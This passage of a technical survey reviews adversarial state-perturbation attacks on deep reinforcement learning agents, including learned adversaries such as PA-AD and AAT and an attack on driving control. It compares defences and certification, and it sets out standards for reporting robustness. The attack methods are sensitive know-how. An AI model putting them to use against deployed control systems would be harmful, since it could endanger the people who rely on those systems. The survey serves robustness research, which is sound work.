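Since the attacker's problem is a decision process, a reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it approximately, as Russo and Proutiere proposed in 2019. Their adversary is a network that takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which a final layer scales down to fit the budget. The victim acts on the perturbed state, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's. A perturbation that does little immediate harm can still earn the adversary a high total reward if it greatly reduces the victim's reward later, so the attacker doesn't need to design a loss function that predicts this delayed effect. Training the adversary requires access to states and rewards but not to the victim's weights.

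The adversary was trained with DDPG because its outputs are continuous. For a deterministic victim, the adversary's Q-value for showing ŝ is −Q̃(s, π(ŝ)), where Q̃ is again the value under continued attacks. An attacker who knows the policy can backpropagate this value through the victim, as with the critic loss, but the gradient is used to update the adversary's weights instead of a single perturbation.

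Russo and Proutiere compared their adversary with the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, the strongest gradient attack they had found. DRQN is a version of DQN with memory. With a Euclidean budget of 0.05, the average losses of return were:

| Task | Victim | Gradient attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-car | DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| Mountain-car | DRQN | 8.2% | 16.8% |
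| Cart-pole | DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| Cart-pole | DRQN | 4.7% | 13.8% |
| Mountain-car, continuous actions | DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | DDPG | −0.4% | 17.9% |

The gradient attack had almost no effect on the two DDPG victims. The learned adversary still found harmful perturbations, perhaps because it does not depend on the critic's gradient at the victim's own action. Training drives that gradient towards zero. The DRQN agents lost less than the DQN agents, but each task had only one DRQN agent.

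Gradients can also speed up the adversary's learning. In one experiment by Russo and Proutiere, the adversary explored part of the time in the direction that makes the victim's least likely action more probable, weighted by the same preference gap that Lin and colleagues use for timing. The mountain-car agent's average return was −103 without an attack and −135 under the gradient attack alone. It was −163 under an adversary that explored at random and −174 under one that explored with gradients, though the benefit of exploring with gradients depended strongly on the settings.

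Images are harder for the adversary because it has to output a number for every pixel. For Pong, Russo and Proutiere reduced the state to four numbers: the ball's two coordinates and the height of each paddle. Their adversary could shift one of these by a single pixel. After about 500 episodes of training, it reduced the DQN agent's score from the maximum to close to the minimum. These changes survive conversion to an 8-bit image, unlike the tiny perturbations of Huang and colleagues, but the attacker has to know which four numbers matter.

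Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained adversaries with PPO against simulated walking robots. The learned adversary did more damage than random noise, a V(ŝ) attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa on all four robots. Robust Sarsa left the Ant and HalfCheetah robots almost stationary, with small positive returns, while the learned adversary made them run backwards, for returns of −872 and −660. A loss that only lowers the quality of the current action does not specifically favor a sustained backward run, but an adversary trained on whole episodes can discover one by trial and error.

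### A learned director and a gradient step

An adversary that perturbs all 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent must learn an output for each one, although the agent chooses among at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), therefore splits the attack into two parts. A learned network, the director, chooses how the agent's behaviour should change, and a gradient attack, the actor, then finds a perturbation that produces the change.

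If the victim always takes its top-ranked action, the director names a target action â, and the actor maximises

π(â | ŝ) − the highest probability of any other action

If the victim samples its actions, the director outputs a direction d, with one number per action and a sum of zero. With three actions, d = (−1, 0, 1) means moving probability from A to C and leaving B alone. The actor maximises

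‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ + λ · cos(π(ŝ) − π(s), d)

The first term increases with the size of the change in the action probabilities, and the cosine increases as that change aligns with the chosen direction. For continuous actions, the director chooses a target action vector and the actor minimises the distance to it. Sun and colleagues use a single FGSM step for the actor and note that PGD could improve it.

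The director learns by trial and error from the victim's reward with the sign reversed, feedback that a fixed worst-action rule doesn't receive. In the two-state task, the director would learn to choose "go on" as the target action in state 1 if the actor can produce the bad action in state 2, and "stop" if it can't.

Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director and a perfect actor together form a strongest adversary. They do this partly by showing that the actor can always push as far as the budget allows. For given values of Q̃, the victim's expected return is linear in its action probabilities, so if a small move in some direction does harm, a larger one does more. The guarantee doesn't cover the version they ran, because a single FGSM step may miss the best perturbation and the director may not find the best strategy.

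They tested PA-AD on seven DQN agents and six A2C agents (A2C is a synchronous version of A3C). "End-to-end" is an adversary that outputs the whole perturbation, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper. Average returns over 1,000 episodes included:

| Victim | ε | No attack | Untargeted, FGSM | Untargeted, 10 steps with momentum | Worst-action, 10 steps | MAD, 10 steps | End-to-end | PA-AD |
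|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Pong, A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 18 | 20 | −13 |

PA-AD produced the lowest return against all 13 agents, although its lead was negligible in some cases, such as Seaquest with DQN. It used one gradient step per frame, while three of the other attacks used ten. The end-to-end adversary, trained for the same number of frames as PA-AD, did hardly more damage than random noise. At these very small budgets, the worst-action attack was weaker than the untargeted one in six of the seven DQN games. One likely reason is that the budget was often too small to make the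 agent rank the worst action highest.

On the walking robots, whose observations have only 11 to 111 numbers, the end-to-end adversary was a much stronger competitor:

| Robot | Inputs | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | End-to-end | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
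| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD's advantage was largest on Ant, which has the most inputs, but it was weaker than the end-to-end adversary on HalfCheetah. Unlike the end-to-end adversary, PA-AD also needs the victim's weights.

These attacks require a lot of training. For the Atari DQN agents, the director trained for 5 million frames, almost as many as the 6 million used to train the victims. For the robots, Sun and colleagues report the strongest of 50 trained adversaries, compared with the best of 30 critics for Robust Sarsa. After training, however, each attack takes only one pass through the director and one FGSM step.

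### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Later work also pairs a learned planner with a separate gradient attack. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a SAC policy chooses a harmful driving action, and an iterated form of FGSM finds the perturbation that induces it. The SAC policy maximises its own reward over many time steps to cause safety failures.

He and colleagues replace the director with a transformer, the network design behind language models, and call the attack AAT. The transformer learns from recorded attacks. Its inputs are recent states, actions and perturbations, along with the advantage of a perturbation, which measures how much better it is for the attacker than is typical in that state. To limit overestimates, they divide each advantage A by 1 + λ|A|. With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, while one of 9 becomes 0.9. During an attack, a second network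 predicts the highest advantage available, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match that advantage in one forward pass.

In Breakout, the victims' average returns over ten runs were:

| Attack | DQN | PPO | DQN, via substitute | PPO, via substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 427 | 356 | 427 |
| FGSM at every step | 34 | 41 | 118 | 130 |
| Lin and colleagues' timed attack | 58 | 44 | 68 | 69 |
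| PA-AD | 46 | 66 | 98 | 100 |
| AAT | 7 | 7 | 28 | 20 |

AAT was much stronger than PA-AD. When PA-AD and plain FGSM both had the victim's weights, PA-AD did less damage. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on Breakout, where an A2C agent scored 86 under FGSM and 44 under PA-AD. He and colleagues say PA-AD was weak because it considers only the current state and ignores previous perturbations. But PA-AD's director trains on future reward, and the strongest attack on a victim without memory doesn't need to know past perturbations. A poorly trained director or the different perturbation budget, which He and colleagues measure in the Euclidean norm, seems a more likely cause.

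Past perturbations matter when the victim has memory. In the DreamerV3 agents that Wang and colleagues attacked, unrelated perturbations in successive frames partly cancel out in the agent's memory. Their attack therefore starts each search from the previous frame's solution and averages the new solution with the old one. In the walking task, even a single fixed perturbation added to every frame lowered the return by 23%, almost as much as their attack did. MAD's perturbations varied about 14 times as much from frame to frame as those of their attack, and had hardly any effect. The two attacks also use different losses, so the difference in frame-to-frame variation may not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues' attack doesn't plan ahead, because its loss measures only the current value estimate.

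Learned adversaries are now also used to test defences. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) freezes each defended agent and trains a new DQN to attack it, so the adversary can adapt to that defence. Using a learned adversary while training the victim requires more training, because each has to keep adapting to the other. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that this doubles the number of interactions with the environment.

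## How the choice of attack changes the measured robustness

A policy's return under one attack is an upper limit on its return under the strongest attack with the same budget. If the return stays high, either the policy is robust or the attack missed the harmful perturbations. Running other attacks on the same policy can help distinguish these cases.

### Five attacks on the same agents

Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on each of their PPO agents. Some agents had ordinary training. Others, called SA-PPO (SA for "state-adversarial"), are the regularised agents from the earlier comparison. The average returns over 50 episodes were:

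| Task | Agent | No attack | Random noise | Lowest V(ŝ) | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Robust Sarsa and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,475 | 4,572 | 4,343 | 2,168 | 2,076 |
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,704 | 3,709 | 3,698 | 3,443 | 1,236 | 1,224 |
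| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO | 6,401 | 6,208 | 6,398 | 6,380 | 4,707 | 4,690 |

Robust Sarsa leaves the ordinary Walker2d agent with 20% of its return. The same agent keeps about 97% or more under the first three attacks, which makes it look as robust as the SA-PPO agent. The V(ŝ) attack has the wrong objective, and MAD changed the robot's actions but didn't stop it from walking. Only Robust Sarsa uses an estimate of how much each change of action would reduce future reward.

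On Humanoid, MAD did almost as much damage as Robust Sarsa, even though it uses no value estimate. The likely reason is that Humanoid's observation has 376 numbers, compared with 17 for Walker2d. Zhang and colleagues computed an upper bound on the KL divergence that a perturbation could cause. It was about 32 for the ordinary Hopper and Walker2d agents and 925,140 for the ordinary Humanoid agent. Such bounds are loose, but they suggest that an attacker can push the Humanoid's joints so far that it falls over no matter which joints move. Hopper's results fall between those of Walker2d and Humanoid. The V(ŝ) attack and MAD both did serious damage, but Robust Sarsa did more.

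No loss was the strongest everywhere. Against ordinary DDPG agents, whose training critic does estimate Q-values, the average returns were:

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Training critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Robust Sarsa and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 1,473 | 187 | 180 | 336 | 142 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 2,745 | 606 | 2,056 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 |
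| Reacher | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 | −27.9 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,301 | 1,564 | 959 | 790 |

The pendulum agent kept a perfect score under four of the five attacks and lost nearly all of it under the fifth. Robust Sarsa was the weakest of the gradient attacks on Ant and Reacher. Adding MAD to it strengthened the attack in three tasks and weakened it in the other two. Zhang and colleagues tried several weights for the combination and reported the lowest return. They apparently did not try a weight of 1 on the critic, which would have reproduced Robust Sarsa and so kept the combination from being the weaker attack.

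### Training against a weak attack

Zhang and colleagues also trained DDPG agents with the critic attack applied at half of the time steps. The resulting Hopper agent had a return of 2,694 without an attack. It kept 66% of that return under the critic attack but only 1.5%, a score of 41, under Robust Sarsa. The ordinary agent scored 606 under Robust Sarsa, so the training seems to have made the agent more fragile. The pendulum agent trained in the same way scored 703 under the critic attack and 39 under Robust Sarsa. Testing these agents only with the critic attack would have missed most of the damage.

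Early work on Atari had the same problem. In a second 2017 paper, Behzadan and Munir trained DQN agents on perturbed frames. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), these perturbations maximise the temporal-difference error, the mismatch between successive value estimates. The training raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5. Zhang and colleagues later trained agents with half the frames under attack and tested them with ten-step PGD, and the Pong score was again −21.

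### Atari agents and certified actions

Those tests used the untargeted loss and a budget of 1/255, which is one brightness level of an 8-bit image. SA-DQN is the DQN version of the regularised agent. Its extra training term penalises the network whenever a perturbation could bring another action's Q-value too close to that of the preferred action. Zhang and colleagues searched for that perturbation with PGD in one version and bounded its effect with convex relaxation in the other. The ordinary agent's results for Road Runner come from Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then under ten-step PGD:

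| Game | Ordinary DQN | Trained under attack | SA-DQN, PGD | SA-DQN, relaxation | Certified actions, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 34 / 24 | 30 / 30 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| Road Runner | 43,390 / 0 | 22,944 / 14 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

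Zhang and colleagues then attacked the relaxation agents with 50 steps, and the agents' returns did not fall any further. This check is weaker than it sounds, because their PGD attack keeps the same loss, still starts from the clean observation, and typically uses steps of ε/K, where K is the number of steps. With that step size, 50 steps reach no further than 10 and only make the search finer.

The certified share is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on an attack. For each alternative action, convex relaxation gives an upper limit on how far its Q-value could exceed that of the preferred action under any allowed perturbation. If no limit is above zero, no attack within the budget can change the decision. In Pong and Freeway this held at every step of the test episodes, so no attack within the budget could have changed their returns. The guarantee does not extend to episodes with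 other starting conditions.

The worst return is hard to compute unless every action is certified. If each of n steps allows m actions, there are mⁿ possible sequences to check (the paper prints nᵐ), which is over a billion for 30 steps with two actions each. An action can also lack a certificate when no attack exists, because the bounds used to certify it can be loose. The SA-DQN agents trained with PGD had no certified actions, yet the one in Pong never lost a point under PGD.

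Oikarinen and colleagues proposed an estimate that takes less computation, the Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At each time step, they compute limits on every Q-value, list the actions that an attacker might be able to induce, and make the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value. For SA-DQN in Road Runner, the return was 44,300 under PGD but 0 by this measure, so the PGD result is very weak evidence of the agent's robustness. They trained their own agent with RADIAL, which penalises overlap between the possible Q-values of good and bad actions. It scored 44,445 under PGD and 45,770 by the greedy measure.

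The greedy measure can underestimate robustness because it may pick actions that no allowed perturbation can induce. It can also overestimate robustness because, like the worst-action attack in the two-state task, it doesn't plan ahead. On short Freeway episodes, it matched an exhaustive search at three of five budgets. At the other two, it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and overestimated robustness in the rest.

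### What later defences faced

Oikarinen and colleagues tested their simulated robots only under MAD. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, put RADIAL and four other defences through stronger tests. ATLA trains the agent against a learned end-to-end adversary, and PA-ATLA trains it against PA-AD. WocaR, their own method, trains an extra critic to estimate the lowest return that an attacker could force, using computed limits on the actions that a perturbation can induce. On Walker2d with a budget of 0.05, the average returns were:

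| Defence | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | End-to-end adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| ATLA | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| RADIAL | 5,251 | 4,494 | 3,572 | 3,320 | 1,395 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| WocaR | 4,156 | 4,177 | 4,093 | 3,770 | 2,722 |

RADIAL has the highest return under MAD, the attack its developers used, but loses 73% of its return under PA-AD. ATLA keeps 95% of its return under the kind of adversary it trained against, but only 32% under PA-AD. PA-ATLA likewise did better on Hopper under PA-AD, the attack it trained against, scoring 2,521 compared with 1,529 under the end-to-end adversary. The end-to-end adversary was therefore stronger than PA-AD in this case, although Liang and colleagues describe PA-AD as the strongest attack.

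Their Atari results are harder to interpret. With a budget of 3/255, the average returns in two of the four games were:

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | FGSM | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary DQN | 34.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| Freeway | RADIAL | 33.1 | 33.2 | 16.4 | 10.8 |
| Freeway | WocaR | 31.2 | 31.4 | 19.8 | 12.3 |
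| Road Runner | Ordinary DQN | 45,527 | 0 | 2,985 | 203 |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 44,638 | 20,678 | 4,214 | 5,516 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL | 44,675 | 38,576 | 8,476 | 1,290 |
| Road Runner | WocaR | 44,156 | 38,720 | 10,545 | 8,239 |

PGD and FGSM both push the agent away from its preferred action here. PGD did more damage to the ordinary agents, as expected, since it takes ten steps and FGSM takes one. But FGSM did more damage to all three defended agents in all four games. Liang and colleagues also tried PGD with 50 steps, and the defended agents' returns did not fall further.

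Masked gradients could explain this, but a second oddity suggests a problem with how the budget was applied. At 1/255, SA-DQN's Freeway score fell from 30.0 to 27.2 under FGSM and to 20.1 under PA-AD. Zhang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues had both certified 100% of SA-DQN's actions in Freeway at that budget, which rules out any fall. Liang and colleagues may have tested different weights. If they used the same weights, the FGSM and PA-AD attacks must have exceeded the certified budget. PGD left the score at 30.0, so a difference in how the attack programs apply the budget would explain both oddities. Until this is resolved, comparisons between defences within one column are safer than comparisons between attacks.

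Later papers report the same weakness. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, early robust methods "were not robust enough against stronger attacks". *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some barely visible changes to the observation can defeat the defences of Zhang and colleagues.

The tests in newer work still vary widely. The defense in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* cleans each observation in three ways (added noise, an autoencoder and a projection onto fewer dimensions) and averages the results. Its tests include FGSM. An attacker who knows the filters could differentiate through them, so a test that used only the unfiltered policy's gradient would overstate the protection. The agents that Schott and colleagues trained in 2026 faced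 only single-step attacks, which are an easier test than the newly trained adversaries in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*.

### The RoAd-RL benchmark

The June 2026 benchmark by Mohan and colleagues compares defences that filter the observation before it reaches the policy. It covers DQN, PPO and SAC agents in LunarLander and a highway driving simulator, with budgets from 0 to 0.05 and 600 episodes per setting.

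The three attacks are FGSM, PGD and JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack). By default, PGD takes ten steps, with an optional random start, and JSMA changes the two most influential inputs at each iteration. All three maximise the same loss, which the paper calls the policy loss, but it gives no formula for any of the algorithms. If this loss is untargeted, it doesn't distinguish a fatal action from a harmless one, however well an attack maximises it. For Zhang and colleagues' ordinary Walker2d agent, a benchmark without a value-based loss could have shown the agent keeping 97% of its return under attack when the correct figure was 20%.

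The attack has access to the policy but not to the filter applied to the observations. Smoothing, which averages the last three observations, raised the SAC agent's score under PGD in LunarLander from 0.590 to 0.752, where 1 is the score without an attack. If an attacker changes one input by +ε, −ε and +ε in three successive frames, the average moves by only ε/3. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can use +ε every time and move the average by the full ε. The benchmark does not test such an attacker, so its scores for defences are optimistic.

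The same filter nearly halved the SAC agent's score in the driving simulator, although the attacks alone had not harmed that agent. In LunarLander, two other filters, which clip or replace suspicious readings, did more harm than any attack. The DQN agent's score fell to about −0.5 with one and −2.0 with the other. These results are useful because they don't depend on a strong attack.

Some of the apparent robustness has other explanations. The PPO agent in the driving simulator scored 1.000 under every combination of attack and filter, including the filters that ruined other agents' performance. It probably takes the same actions whatever it observes, like the "always stay" policy in the three-state example. The PPO agent in LunarLander scored up to 1.47 under attack without a filter. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to a weak starting policy that small perturbations sometimes improve,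 and warn against reading it as robustness.

The benchmark's score is an area under a curve over many budgets, so it can also be high for an agent that fails completely at one of them. An agent that keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and then declines linearly to zero at 0.05 still scores 0.75.

### Standards for reporting an attack

Return has to be the main measure, because small changes in an agent's actions can eliminate most of it. Zhang and colleagues computed how far perturbations could move each action of their regularised DDPG Hopper agent. On average, the possible outputs spanned at most 0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1. The Robust Sarsa attack still cut the agent's return from 3,128 to 1,258. The changes may have been larger in a few states, but reporting only the average change in action would have made this agent look nearly immune.

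A robustness score should be the lowest return over several attacks with different losses, including at least one that uses a value estimate. Even five attacks may be too few. Zhang and colleagues list 884 as the ordinary Humanoid agent's return under the strongest attack, but an attack they also tested, using Sarsa without the robustness penalty, lowered it to 716.

Taking the lowest of many noisy averages also tends to give a value that is too low. Liang and colleagues trained 100 adversaries of each learned type per agent and reported the worst result. If 100 adversaries were equally strong and each average had a standard error of 50, the lowest average would typically be about 125 below the true value. Running the selected attack again on new episodes removes this bias.

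A report should give the search's number of steps, step size, starting point and number of restarts, and show how changing each one affects the results. The 50-step tests changed the number of steps and perhaps the step size. Testing a larger step size and random starts would have been more informative for the defended Atari agents, where a single large step appeared to do more damage than 50 small ones.

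A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without its norm and units. In Zhang and colleagues' DDPG experiments, the budget for each input is measured in standard deviations of that input during normal operation, so the budget of 1.5 for Reacher is 30 times the budget of 0.05 for Walker2d relative to normal variation. RoAd-RL uses the same values of ε for all agents, but ε limits the maximum norm of the perturbation for agents with discrete actions and the Euclidean norm for agents with continuous actions. The driving simulator has 25 inputs, so a Euclidean limit of 0.05 lets all of them change by only 0.01 each, compared with 0.05 each under the maximum norm. The SAC agent may therefore look more robust than the DQN agent partly because its attacker was limited to smaller perturbations.

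Retraining the same algorithm can change the result as much as changing the attack. At a budget of 0.05, MAD reduced the return of ordinary Walker2d agents by 3% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 36% in Liang and colleagues' tests. At a smaller budget of 0.0375, it reduced the return by 46% in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues trained each DDPG variant 11 times and reported the agent with the median return under its strongest attack. RoAd-RL uses three random seeds for the test episodes but lists only one trained agent per algorithm and task, so how much its results would vary with retraining is unknown.
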